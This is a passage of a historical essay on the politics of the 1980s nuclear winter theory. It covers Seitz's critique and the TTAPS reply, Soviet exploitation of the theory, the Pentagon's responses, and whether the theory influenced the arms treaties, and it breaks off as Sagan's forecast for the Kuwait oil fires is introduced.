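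The strategist Albert Wohlstetter objected to the politics of nuclear winter on grounds that did not depend on the modellers' findings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Winter and Twisted Logic*, he accepted that enough warheads on enough flammable targets might cause a deep freeze, but he objected to people using the theory to defend deterrence by threatening cities, which he found morally repugnant.

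### Russell Seitz's indictment

Russell Seitz, of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, made the fullest case that the theory was political from the start. He published it in *The National Interest*, a conservative foreign-policy journal, in the autumn of 1986, and a shorter version in the *Wall Street Journal* on 5 November. In his account, disarmament activists wanted a scientific successor to Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, foundations and a public relations firm provided the means, and TTAPS provided the numbers. He wrote that the theory had died of a "notorious lack of scientific integrity". The phrase came from a signed comment by Emanuel, but Seitz presented it to his readers as the judgment of *Nature* itself.

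He described the Earth of the TTAPS model as a "featureless, bone-dry billiard ball" under a sun that shone day and night at a third of its strength. The wording is rude, but it recognisably describes a one-dimensional model, and the group had admitted most of these simplifications. He then argued that the forecast depended on some 40 guesses in a row, like 40 coin tosses that all come up heads, and compared the odds to those of being dealt a royal flush. That comparison is wrong, because the chance of 40 heads is about one in a trillion and that of a royal flush in five cards is about one in 650,000.

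The coin-toss analogy is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. A coin toss is either right or wrong, but estimates can be slightly too high or too low, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. They do not cancel if the researchers lean the same way every time. Someone who sets ten factors 20 per cent too high and multiplies them gets about six times the correct result without making one outrageous assumption. Seitz said that TTAPS had leaned towards the worst case in dozens of numbers. The group's later review of its smoke estimate found large errors in both directions, which does not support his claim.

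Seitz did catch Sagan in a serious lapse. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan had quoted a passage from the biologists' paper, then still in press, claiming that "in almost any realistic case" a nuclear exchange between the superpowers was likely to cause an extinction event at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs. According to Seitz, the passage was missing from the version that *Science* printed. Readers of the policy essay therefore got a stronger claim than the biologists published, with the authority of a scientific paper behind it. Seitz concluded that the passage had failed peer review, which is plausible, though it may have been cut for another reason.

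His other complaints about review were partly justified. The April 1983 meeting was closed, Sagan would not release the transcript, and the TTAPS paper replaced 136 pages of data with a reference to a document "in preparation". The ecologist George Woodwell, who co-wrote the biologists' paper, had already answered such criticism in a letter to the *Christian Science Monitor*. In *Scientists on nuclear winter*, Woodwell (1986) wrote that scientists had reviewed the study at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and circulated it widely before the launch. Both men could be right, because many experts saw the work early but an outsider who read *Science* in December 1983 could not have checked the inputs.

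Seitz's account of what remained of the theory was at least as slanted as the publicity he attacked. He reported that Schneider now expected July temperatures above 50 °F (10 °C) in the middle of America after a severe war, and took this to mean that nuclear winter was hard to tell from the coolest days of summer. But maize practically stops growing at 50 °F.

The politics of the peace movement also could not explain why people with other loyalties found cooling. MacCracken, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, had also calculated a steep drop in continental temperatures, although Teller's associates there thought Sagan and Ehrlich's projections might be two or three times too severe. A warning of "atmospheric trauma" appeared on a chart from a February 1984 Defense Nuclear Agency briefing, included in Burr's (2024) collection for the National Security Archive.

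### The reply to Seitz

The TTAPS group answered in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, and Turco wrote separately to *The National Interest*, which did not print his letter. They defended the review of their work and pointed to later studies that supported it. They also attacked Seitz's credentials. Turco called him "actually a stock investment consultant" who was now "dabbling in atmospheric physics", and said he had never been the principal author of a peer-reviewed work in any technical field. The group contrasted this with its own record, including the American Physical Society's Leo Szilard Award, which it had shared with Crutzen and Birks.

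Martin checked these claims and found some of them wrong. Seitz had a faculty appointment at Harvard and had been director of technology assessment at the investment firm Turco named. He had also published in *Nature*, although the item Martin cites is only scientific correspondence.

The two sides also argued over quotations. Seitz had printed disparaging remarks by eminent scientists to show that the consensus Sagan claimed did not exist, and the TTAPS group replied that some of those scientists denied the remarks. Martin wrote to the scientists to check.

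| Scientist | What Seitz printed | What Martin found |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman Dyson | TTAPS was "an absolutely atrocious piece of science" | Dyson did not believe he had said it but could not prove it. Martin thinks his 1988 book confirms the general view. |
| Richard Feynman | The group did not know what it was talking about | Feynman could not remember whether the quotation was accurate. |
| Jonathan Katz | "Humbug" | Katz confirmed it. |
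| Victor Weisskopf | The science was terrible, but perhaps the psychology was good | Weisskopf did not remember it and might have said "unreliable". He thought the theory plausible but unproven. |
| Kosta Tsipis | A Soviet scientist had called the modellers fools playing with toys | Tsipis recalled a milder Soviet objection, made during a discussion of the one-dimensional model. |
| Michael McElroy | The group had "stacked the deck" | McElroy did not reply. |

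Only one of the six confirmed his quotation outright, which reflects poorly on a writer who was accusing others of lacking integrity. But the TTAPS letter had faults too. It said that Weisskopf "forcefully" denied his remark, whereas he told Martin that he did not remember it and that he did consider the science unreliable. It also said that Tsipis "flatly denies the whole thing". Tsipis explained in a memo that Sagan had telephoned him and that they had agreed newspaper readers would struggle with the difference between one-dimensional and three-dimensional models, so Sagan would say only that Tsipis denied discussing the three-dimensional kind. The published letter simplified this further. It also cited the transcript of the closed meeting, which its readers could not check.

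The attack on Seitz's credentials probably did the group little harm among scientists. Martin observes that the scientific critics of nuclear winter did not rush to defend him. But it was a poor answer for readers of the *Journal*, because Seitz had told them that celebrated scientists were using their prestige to sell a weak theory. The group responded by listing its members' prizes, when it could have pointed out that 10 °C in July would ruin the harvest.

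Three decades after the reply, Seitz's *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) still presented the Feynman remark as the physicist's conclusion about TTAPS. Other critics have simplified the story further. An Independent Institute account calls Sagan "the main author and driving force" of a paper whose lead author was Turco.

### What is possible and what is likely

Martin's 1988 article is the most careful examination of the charge that politics had shaped the science. Martin was a critic of the military and had written a book called *Uprooting War*, so his criticism of the TTAPS and biologists' papers is hard to attribute to hostility. He identified four choices that all favoured the worst case: war scenarios with no detailed strategic rationale, a sharp threshold that later researchers discounted or qualified, the prominence given to land temperatures that left out the warming effect of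 the sea, and the biologists' mention of extinction without a supporting argument.

The targeting problem extended beyond TTAPS. The *Los Angeles Times* article criticized a Swedish study in which nuclear weapons fell on Jakarta, Bombay and New Delhi, where neither superpower had any military presence.

Martin concluded that the papers were not "value-neutral" and that their assumptions, and the results featured in their abstracts and main diagrams, pushed readers towards certain conclusions. He did not accuse the scientists of dishonesty, and he thought the critics selected evidence in the same way. His method, from the sociology of science, deliberately avoids judging who is correct, so it can show which conclusion a choice favours but not how much the choice changes the results. For land temperatures, the modellers showed the size of the effect when they added winds, seasons and oceans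 and found roughly half the cooling.

His most useful point concerns the burden of proof. TTAPS and the biologists assumed that their task was to show that the worst might happen. The critics wanted to know the most likely outcome, and they expected the other side to demonstrate nuclear winter with a high degree of certainty. Each side could therefore use the same gap in knowledge to support its position. If nobody knows how much soot a burning city produces, TTAPS and the biologists conclude that nobody can rule out catastrophe, while the critics conclude that it is unproven.

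In 1990, Turco and colleagues published a range that ran from the loss of about a third of the sunlight to almost total darkness. Each side could therefore base a true statement on it and regard the other side's statement as misleading.

The appropriate standard depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to store more grain has good reason to look at the more severe estimates, because grain is cheap compared with famine. A government deciding whether to scrap nine tenths of its nuclear weapons, which it believes prevent war, faces a possible catastrophe either way and needs probabilities for both. Sagan treated the second decision like the first. His critics often treated a lack of proof as a reason to keep existing policy, although that policy also carried risks that nobody had quantified.

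Martin also thought the scientists had made trouble for themselves by insisting they were not discussing policy. The organisers of the Washington conference had excluded nuclear strategy to avoid distracting from the "central scientific message". When Ralph Nader asked Sagan whether a successful first strike would amount to suicide for the attacker, Sagan replied that this was a policy area and that he did not want to discuss it at length. When pressed, he said there was an excellent chance that if "Nation A" attacked "Nation B", Nation A would have committed suicide. The exchange shows how difficult it was to keep the science separate from policy. Sagan was entitled to recommend a policy, and he did so openly in *Foreign Affairs*, but by presenting the conference as pure science he gave critics grounds to question his candour as well as his policy.

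### The Soviet connection

Seitz wrote that Soviet propagandists had "seized upon" nuclear winter to weaken the Western alliance. Good evidence supports this. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment prepared with two other intelligence agencies, described a large, well-coordinated propaganda campaign. The campaign was aimed mainly at the world's scientists, through whom Moscow hoped to persuade Western publics that the United States needed no new weapons. The analysts had debriefed a recent Soviet defector who knew about the research. They reported that Soviet scientists admitted errors in private but kept repeating the party line in public.

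Leon Gouré, who studied Soviet publications for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, reached the same conclusion and continued the work in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Gouré, 1986). The CIA and the Pentagon both had an interest in finding propaganda, but some of the evidence was public. Soviet accounts often concluded that nuclear war of any size would end the human race or reduce it to below a prehistoric level, and no model supported that.

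Gouré and the CIA's analysts also found that Soviet scientists had taken their ideas, data and models almost entirely from the United States. The Air Force reviewers likewise found little independence among the early calculations. These findings undercut the claim made by four scientists in Moscow, at the climax of the Washington launch, that they had reached the same conclusions independently. The CIA's analysts were less reliable on the physics. They put the smoke from the 100-megaton case at 130 trillion tons, about a million times too much, probably because somebody wrote tons for grams. However, they did not claim to judge whether the theory was true.

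Their finding is also strong evidence against Sergei Tretyakov's claim that the KGB created the idea of nuclear winter to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Europe. Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, told the journalist Pete Earley for *Comrade J* (2008) that false Soviet research had reached Western peace groups and the journal *Ambio*. But the CIA dated the start of Soviet research to 1983, a year after *Ambio* published Crutzen and Birks, and traced the ideas from America to Moscow. American intelligence had every reason to expose a KGB invention, yet at the time it found only that the Soviet Union was exploiting an American idea. Crutzen and Birks had arrived at the smoke problem through a calculation about smog, using measurements Crutzen had made in Brazil. Tretyakov's story explains none of this and should carry very little weight without supporting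 documents.

The disappearance of Vladimir Aleksandrov, the leading Soviet modeller, gave such stories much of their appeal. Revkin (1986), in *The Curious Case of Vladimir Alexandrov*, traced his career through interviews with colleagues and officials. Aleksandrov had visited American laboratories since 1978 and learned to use a Cray supercomputer in Colorado, which ran a simulation in six minutes that took 48 hours in Moscow. By 1984 he was travelling constantly as a spokesman, and in public he held to the early, severe forecast after other scientists had begun to revise it. On 1 March 1985 the Pentagon issued a report to Congress, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), which dismissed his model as "borrowed" and "obsolete" in a section on Soviet activities.

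Four weeks later Aleksandrov flew to Spain to address a conference of nuclear-free towns in Córdoba. Soviet embassy officials met him at Madrid airport and took him to the embassy for about half an hour. His Spanish driver said he came out asking urgently for a bar and got drunk within minutes, which was unlike the man his American friends knew. He vanished in Madrid on 31 March. People have since suggested that he defected, that one side or the other kidnapped or killed him, and that he was about to renounce nuclear winter. Revkin later told the Pulitzer Center that he was "almost assuredly dead", and MacCracken said nobody knew what had happened or why. The historian Giulia Rispoli has reopened the question, and il manifesto's *Vladimir Aleksandrov's inconvenient climate predictions* likens the discrediting of his findings to attacks on climate science today.

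These theories have little evidence behind them, and none bears on whether nuclear war would cool the climate. Even if Aleksandrov had been about to recant, he could have withdrawn only his own simulation, which American teams had already surpassed.

The Soviet authorities were also less comfortable with the theory than their propaganda implied. Knoblauch, reviewing research by the historian Paul Rubinson, writes that Vladimir Brodsky and the Moscow Trust Group, an independent peace group, demonstrated to publicise nuclear winter inside the Soviet Union. The state tried Brodsky for "aggravated hooliganism".

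### The Marshall Institute

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway directed the charge of political motive at the critics of nuclear winter. In Knoblauch's summary of their account, hardline anticommunists formed the George C. Marshall Institute to oppose the arms-control efforts of the Union of Concerned Scientists, to which Sagan belonged. Oreskes and Conway treat the attack on nuclear winter as part of a longer campaign against inconvenient science that began with tobacco and continued with climate change. The bleu255 web page *1985 Science Letter On a "Nuclear Winter", S. Fred Singer*, which draws on their book, says the astrophysicist Robert Jastrow founded the institute in 1984 in response to growing opposition to SDI and recruited the physicist Frederick Seitz. A companion page, *1986 The National Interest fall issue with Russell Seitz*, describes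 Russell Seitz as Frederick's cousin and says the institute partly funded his article.

A personal website is thin evidence for the funding claim, but if the claim is right, readers of *The National Interest* had good reason to want to know about it. As an explanation of the whole controversy, the account has the same weakness as Seitz's. Maddox and Singer had published criticism by February 1984, when the institute was at most a few weeks old. Rathjens wanted arms control, and Thompson and Schneider had helped to build the theory they revised. The institute may well have helped to spread the criticism, but neither its politics nor the peace movement's can show whether the criticism was correct.

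The charge of advocacy is fair against the way a few people presented the work. Sagan and Ehrlich described a possible outcome as close to certain before other scientists could read the papers, and they claimed more agreement than they had. The evidence does not show that anyone faked the predicted cooling or that Moscow invented it. But the damage extended to scientists who had never joined the publicity campaign. Emanuel had condemned the "recent literature" as a whole, and by 1986 much of that literature was theirs. That April, Schneider, Thompson and Covey, who had already done more than most critics to moderate the forecast, found themselves explaining in *Nature* that they tried "to refrain from political advocacy".

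## What governments did with the claim, 1984 to 1991

Congress held a hearing on the smoke problem in September 1982, in response to Crutzen and Birks and before anyone had published an estimate of the temperature change. Scouras and colleagues list further testimony by Sagan, other researchers and their critics in May, June and September 1984 and in March 1985. By then officials had their own evidence from an internal study that MacCracken and others at Livermore finished in August 1983, which Burr (2024) describes in *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War*. For a war with about 6,300 warheads and 5,300 megatons, the Livermore researchers estimated that smoke could cut the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more and cool continental land by up to 30 °C. They warned that their calculation wrongly assumed the smoke would not disturb the atmosphere.

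The administration therefore could not treat the theory as Sagan's private opinion, and its experts mostly did not try to. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's adviser on nuclear weapons said the Defense Department and scientists in general "ought to be a bit chagrined" at having overlooked the smoke. Officials disagreed with Sagan mainly about what to do in response to the theory.

In 1984 Representative Timothy Wirth of Colorado and Senator William Cohen of Maine pressed for an official answer, and Congress required one in the annual defence authorization act. Weinberger had until 1 March 1985 to review the science, evaluate its implications for nuclear strategy, targeting, procurement, arms control and civil defence, and explain how the department would act on them. He also had to report what the Soviet Union was doing with the research.

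### Weinberger's seventeen pages

Weinberger gave nine pages to the science, six to policy and two to Soviet activities. He accepted the basic mechanism but wrote that no one could predict, "even in gross terms", how large, long or widespread any cooling would be. He quoted a task force of the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, which thought the evidence ruled out neither a war with no lasting effect on the climate nor one followed by months of frost.

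His most specific example of the uncertainty was wildfires. Two researchers at a Pentagon contractor had studied 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, each with its own weather and vegetation. Their smoke estimate was lower than the TTAPS assumption by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. This was a serious criticism of one input, and the TTAPS group itself later cut its estimate of soot from vegetation to almost nothing. But wildfires had supplied only about a third of the smoke in the TTAPS baseline. Without them, the war would still have produced about 150 Tg of smoke, mostly from cities.

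Weinberger concluded that the possibility of climatic effects only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and that the existing means of preventing it (deterrence, negotiated arms reductions and SDI) "remain fundamentally sound". He gave several reasons for keeping deterrence as it was. He said American forces had already become less dangerous to the climate, because over about 20 years the country had cut the number of its weapons by some 30 per cent and their total yield by nearly a factor of four. American strategy, he added, did not target populations. He also argued that large one-sided cuts would make a Soviet attack more likely, and that the cuts Moscow might soon accept would not greatly reduce the consequences of a war.

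He also rejected the idea that fear of nuclear winter would itself deter the Soviet Union. Nobody could be sure that Soviet leaders expected a climatic disaster from every attack the United States needed to deter, or that they would act on that expectation in a crisis. This is a good reply to Sagan's claim that a first strike would be suicidal.

The rest of the argument is weaker. Total yield is a poor guide to how much smoke a war would produce, as the TTAPS scenario of an attack on cities had shown, and Sagan had already pointed out that many military targets lie in or beside cities. More fundamentally, Weinberger treated the prevention of war as a complete answer. If nuclear winter makes a failure of deterrence far more destructive, whether the policy is sound depends on how likely deterrence is to fail, which he did not estimate.

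Weinberger also used the predicted climate effects to argue against a nuclear freeze. He wrote that halting new weapons would also halt the trend towards more accurate ones that do less unintended damage. *Reason* made much the same argument against the moderates that year.

Cohen had asked for a thorough evaluation and doubted that 17 pages could contain one. Weinberger's report hardly discussed biological effects, although the law named them, and did not examine how a nuclear winter would affect military operations. Even Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, found it "mostly mush". Congress ordered another report, due by March 1986. Burr writes that key senators found the second report inadequate too, and the public still cannot read it.

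### The same finding as a case for missile defence

Reagan spoke of the danger in stronger terms than his Defense Secretary. In February 1984 he told Neil Kinnock, the leader of Britain's Labour Party, that a nuclear winter was "theoretically possible". On 11 February 1985, in remarks included in Retro Report's documentary, he said that many reputable scientists expected no one to win a nuclear war, because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". He cited the eruption of Tambora, asking what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could cause a famine. Maccabee had used the same eruption in *Reason* to argue that the cooling would be mild.

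The president went well beyond the National Research Council's two-month-old report, which had avoided any firm forecast, but he did not commit himself to Sagan's remedy. Scouras and colleagues note that Reagan used nuclear winter to justify SDI. Weinberger argued that a shield would destroy warheads before they could start fires and would leave an attacker unsure of success. In time, it might make ballistic missiles worth so little that both sides would give them up. He wrote that even a single layer of defence might limit the atmospheric effects more than any reductions the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon.

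That comparison can be right on its own terms. The American proposal of the time would have cut ballistic-missile warheads by about a third. If an enemy launched 10,000 warheads at a shield that stopped 70 per cent, 3,000 would arrive, whereas a one-third cut with no shield would let through about 6,700. But the shield did not exist, and, as Sagan had objected, an enemy could build more missiles. Weinberger answered that the Soviet Union had quadrupled its weapons since 1972, when the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences, so leaving America undefended had not restrained it. That is evidence against the idea that vulnerability brings restraint, but it does not show how Moscow would respond to a shield.

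Weinberger also used the uncertainty selectively. He thought the science too immature to support new measures to protect the climate, yet he wrote that the possibility of climatic effects "adds urgency" to modernizing American weapons. In the administration's defense, it probably wanted the new weapons and SDI for other reasons and was only pointing out an extra benefit. But that also means it was using the finding to argue for decisions it had already made.

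The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* describes a 73-page study that a private firm, Palomar Corporation, delivered to the Defense Nuclear Agency in the summer of 1985. Palomar's analysts agreed that intercepting warheads could make a nuclear winter less likely, but also said that smoke and dust could blind a missile shield's optical sensors and that massive retaliation by the country under attack could make a nuclear winter more likely.

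The study also found mixed effects on the danger of war. Fear of nuclear winter might discourage a first strike with large multiple-warhead missiles. It might also make an attack on command centres more tempting, because that would take far fewer warheads than an attack on missile silos and so raise less smoke. Survivors would need shelter, food, fuel and water for months, but civil defence planners had allowed for only days or weeks. A Pentagon spokeswoman said that the study did not reflect official policy.

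The RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military, had anticipated the difficulty. The abstract of its *Nuclear winter: implications for US and Soviet nuclear strategy* expresses regret that the political atmosphere might obstruct "sober consideration" of the policy questions. By 1985 it was doing so within the government as well as among its critics.

### Research money and war plans

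Weinberger had made any change of policy conditional on better science, so spending on that science is a fair test of how seriously the government took the question. At Keyworth's request, a panel of federal and university scientists drew up a research plan, NOAA's *Interagency Research Report for Assessing Climatic Effects of Nuclear War* (1985). Officials had discussed spending $50 million over five years, but the final plan contained no figures beyond the first year. According to Burr, agencies did not want to take the money from existing programmes, and Keyworth was reluctant to press them.

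Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (1986) followed up in March 1986 with *Nuclear Winter*, which put federal spending on the research at about $3.5 million in fiscal 1985 and $5.5 million in fiscal 1986. Congress gave the Strategic Defense Initiative more than $2.5 billion in fiscal 1986, over 450 times as much. The research money was enough to support good work at Los Alamos, Livermore and NCAR, but it was small for a question on which the Defense Secretary said future policy would depend.

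The auditors also asked what had changed in practice. An official on the planning staff of the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, told them that his office had issued no new guidance in response to nuclear winter and planned none. When planners assessed a weapon's effects, they counted only the immediate blast damage. A White House science official thought that policy assessments were at least four years away. The White House science office then objected that any discussion of policy implications in the draft audit gave the theory more validity than it deserved. The auditors, who had called the theory plausible but very uncertain, declined to change the audit's tone.

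Planners would have had to estimate fires before they could limit smoke, and the military chose not to do that either. The physicist Harold Brode had spent years developing methods to predict fire damage from nuclear weapons, and by the late 1980s they were ready for use in targeting. Burr reports that officials rejected the methods, partly because of cost but mainly because blast alone already caused the damage they needed. A serious effort to reduce the number of weapons in American war plans began in the late 1980s, but Burr does not attribute it to nuclear winter.

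Meanwhile, the Department of Agriculture wanted to know whether SCOPE's conclusions about farming were sound, and an interagency committee asked agricultural and weather experts to check them. The experts modeled maize and soybean growth and reported in March 1988 that there was a high chance of complete crop failure if temperatures fell by 15 °C for a single month of the growing season, even as far south as 36 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Nashville. They also pointed to losses that SCOPE had not stressed, such as irrigated land that would fail when dams broke. They wrote that SCOPE's worst case might be "a gross underestimation" of the effects on people.

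These government experts, reporting through a committee that the White House had set up, described mass starvation as a probable result of nuclear attack. Their temperature threshold fell within the range that modellers still expected after the revisions of 1986. But the White House apparently gave the report no publicity, hardly anyone noticed it, and its finding of probable famine did not by itself create pressure for a policy.

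### Moscow's two audiences

The Soviet government publicly maintained that scientists had proved nuclear winter and that any nuclear war would be a disaster for humanity. This position also let it attack the American idea of a limited nuclear war. Countries outside the two alliances were interested too, because their people could starve after a war they had no part in. The UN General Assembly requested an expert study in December 1985 and again a year later, and the Secretary-General delivered the *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war* (1988).

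Soviet officials were much less eager to apply the finding to their own arsenal. Leon Gouré, the Pentagon's analyst of Soviet publications, told Congress that the only policy implication they cited was that the United States should agree to all Soviet arms-control proposals. He saw no public sign that nuclear winter had affected Soviet strategy or civil defence. Gouré was a critic of Moscow, but American officials had said much the same about their own plans.

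Ordinary Soviet citizens heard little about the theory, although *Sovetskaya Rossiya* covered scientists' warnings in December 1983. The historian Rubinson (2014) argues in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* that the authorities kept the public from learning what a nuclear war would do to the country, and that this gave Soviet dissidents an opportunity.

The Moscow Trust Group, formed in 1982, wanted to build confidence between Soviet and American citizens and refused to blame only one side for the arms race. Nuclear winter gave its members an argument that their government had already endorsed abroad. If Soviet scientists could tell the world that a nuclear war would destroy the attacker as well as the victim, citizens could reasonably ask why the Soviet Union was still adding weapons.

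In October 1985 the Nobel committee awarded its peace prize to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a joint organisation of Soviet and American doctors. Vladimir Brodsky was in prison at the time, after the state had tried him for his part in demonstrations by a separate, tiny group. Knoblauch quotes Rubinson's judgement that nuclear winter became "a symbol of free speech and free information" in the Soviet Union. This is the best-documented case of critics using the theory against a government's policy in a way that the government could not easily answer. However, the courage of the group's members is not evidence that they changed the Soviet leadership's decisions about missiles.

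Some scientists had better access to the leadership. Evgeni Velikhov, who had spoken on the television link with Washington in 1983, became an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev after Gorbachev took office in March 1985. Gorbachev told the American journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that Russian and American models had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be to life on Earth, and that this knowledge was "a great stimulus to us" to act. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who worked with Velikhov on arms control, also told Retro Report that Gorbachev had said the theory affected his thinking.

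### The treaties and the dates

Gorbachev's statement is the main reason to think that the nuclear winter claim helped reduce the arsenals. The order of events is a first test of whether it did.

| Date | Nuclear winter | Weapons and negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 to May 1982 | No forecast of cooling yet | Reagan proposes abolishing intermediate-range missiles, then cutting ballistic-missile warheads by a third |
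| Late 1983 | Public launch and TTAPS paper | American missiles arrive in Western Europe; Soviet negotiators walk out |
| March 1985 | Weinberger's report | Gorbachev takes office; talks resume in Geneva |
| 1986 | "Nuclear autumn" | Soviet stockpile peaks; the Reykjavik summit breaks down over SDI |
| December 1987 | Research continues with less publicity | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
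| January 1990 | TTAPS group publishes its revision | Communist governments in Eastern Europe have just fallen |
| July 1991 | Few new studies | START treaty |

Arms talks resumed in 1985, when official interest in nuclear winter was at its height. The General Accounting Office looked for a connection and found "little to indicate" that nuclear winter had played a part.

The treaties followed older proposals. The 1987 treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in all. Reagan had proposed in November 1981, two years before the TTAPS paper, to eliminate the most important of them, and Weinberger's report repeated the goal. START limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. The American proposal that Weinberger described,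 also older than TTAPS, had set the ballistic missile limit at 5,000.

Neither treaty based its limits on climate effects. Two arsenals of 6,000 warheads total 12,000, six times the top of Sagan's range for the nuclear winter threshold, and neither treaty restricted attacks on cities or refineries. Anyone who claims that the theory of nuclear winter produced these agreements therefore has to show that it made one side more willing to sign terms the other had already proposed.

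The warhead totals do not suggest an early effect on American policy either. The US stockpile was about 23,300 warheads in 1983, 23,600 in 1987 and 19,000 in 1991, according to declassified figures. Most of the fall came after 1989, when the Warsaw Pact was breaking up. The Soviet total, which outsiders can only estimate, probably peaked at 40,000 to 45,000 in 1986 and fell by about a quarter over the next five years. Larger cuts began in the autumn of 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow, when Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each decided to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons.

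Governments also became more willing to disarm as the forecast became less severe. Scientists predicted the deepest cold in 1983 and 1984, when US-Soviet relations were at their worst and no agreement was close. The treaties came after the forecast had become milder. The forecast could still have had influence, since an idea can take years to reach a leader and longer to affect a negotiation, but the timing makes it harder to argue that the most extreme version of the claim was the one that mattered.

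### Influence or later justification

Gorbachev and Reagan had many reasons besides nuclear winter to seek arms reductions. Gorbachev had inherited a weak economy with a huge military burden, and he needed calmer relations with the West to reform it. The Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 showed him how badly his country coped with radiation from a single reactor. American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes, which gave him a direct military reason to negotiate their removal. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons on moral grounds. He had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", two months before Crutzen and Birks published their paper.

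Each of these would have given the leaders a reason to sign even if nobody had proposed nuclear winter. The idea may still have contributed, for example by making it easier for Gorbachev to tell his generals that superiority was useless. His statement of 2000 cannot settle whether it did. He made it 13 years after the first treaty, when he was leading an international environmental organisation and had reason to remember his decisions as a response to a threat to life on Earth. He also called the knowledge a stimulus, which is a weaker claim than saying it determined his policy.

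Velikhov's access to Gorbachev is similarly ambiguous. He told Gorbachev that nuclear war would be a climatic disaster, but also that the Soviet Union could defeat SDI cheaply, so any influence he had could have come from either argument. The SDI argument has a clearer link to the 1987 treaty, because Gorbachev had refused to sign separate agreements on missiles while SDI went ahead, and he dropped that condition in February 1987.

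Burr notes that Vitalii Tsygichko, a retired Soviet military analyst, later claimed that Soviet military experts had reached similar findings in the 1970s. If so, the Soviet military continued its build-up for years after its own experts had identified the danger. Like Gorbachev's claim, Tsygichko's is a recollection and needs the same caution.

Documents from the time would be much better evidence. If nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev, records of Politburo meetings or his advisers' memos from before December 1987 should show someone using it to argue for a particular concession, ideally against an opponent who had to respond. Changes in Soviet war plans to avoid burning cities would be even more convincing, because nobody would make them for propaganda. If the theory was only used to justify decisions, it should appear mainly in speeches and memoirs that came after them. American intelligence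 analysts drew a similar distinction in December 1984. According to the excerpt in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, they knew what Soviet leaders said in public but not what those leaders privately believed, and they listed signs of growing concern to watch for. They did not expect the theory to change Soviet weapons programmes at that stage, because the evidence was not yet convincing enough.

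The same test applies in Washington. The Reagan Library's archival guide, *Nuclear Winter or the Effects Of a Nuclear War* (2021), lists folders on the subject in Keyworth's files and those of the National Security Council's European and Soviet staff, though some of the papers may still be secret. The folders show that people who advised the president on Soviet policy kept track of the issue. To meet the test, a historian would have to find a recommendation in them that depended on nuclear winter.

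Historians disagree about nuclear winter's influence, partly because they looked for different effects. Lawrence Badash, whose *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009) is the fullest history, concluded that the theory was plausible but did little to shape policy. In an earlier article he argued that the Reagan administration had co-opted it to promote deterrence and SDI. Rubinson objects that historians have been too quick to dismiss nuclear winter as a political movement. He finds that it influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons and strengthened dissent in the Soviet Union. According to Knoblauch's summary, he adds that some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, listened.

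Badash and Rubinson can both be right about most of this, because a theory can occupy congressional hearings and embarrass a dictatorship without eliminating any missiles. They differ mainly over how much weight to give Gorbachev. Scouras and colleagues, who reviewed both the science and the policy papers, find "no definitive evidence" that nuclear winter had a significant effect on arms reductions, and they call it speculative to treat the theory as a major cause of the end of the Cold War. In 2023, Robock, Xia and colleagues instead credited the fear of nuclear winter with helping to save the world. They rely heavily on Gorbachev's recollection, which is better evidence for a modest contribution than for a claim that large.

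A foreign relations act for 1986 and 1987 called for the United States to hold talks with Moscow on a joint study. The text that the General Accounting Office quotes is a "sense of the Congress" provision, which expresses Congress's wishes but does not bind the president. Scouras and colleagues overstate the provision when they write that the act required the talks.

The theory could also have affected policy indirectly, by changing public opinion, but it had limited room to do so. In polls from before Sagan's article appeared, most Americans already rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. People who expected to die in the attack itself had little reason to change their views because of a forecast about the climate months later. To isolate the theory's effect, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people about nuclear weapons before and after they learned of it.

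The freeze campaign gives a rougher indication of the claim's influence. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, before the nuclear winter claim was launched, and the Senate rejected a freeze that autumn. In November 1984, when the direst forecast had lost little of its public credibility, Reagan won 49 of the 50 states, and the freeze movement never recovered its earlier strength. Sagan's demand for a nine-tenths cut in nuclear arsenals may have made a freeze look modest, as the freeze's organisers hoped, but it did not win them the votes they lacked.

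## The Kuwait oil fires and the cost to credibility, 1991 to 2006

Until 1991 the forest fires of 1987 were the closest thing to a real test of nuclear winter. A bigger test seemed likely when Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, threatened to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. The TTAPS group had just estimated that oil would supply about a third of the soot in a nuclear war. Sagan was also promoting a new book on nuclear winter that he had written with Turco. He discussed it on American radio in Fresh Air's *Carl Sagan on Preventing Nuclear Winter* (1991) on 8 January 1991, two weeks before the first wells were burning.

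### The forecast and its rivals

On 22 January Sagan appeared on ABC's *Nightline*. According to Discover (1992), he said the effects would be much like those of the Tambora eruption, which led to the "year without a summer" in 1816. Crop failures and starvation seemed "to be in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for much of the Northern Hemisphere.

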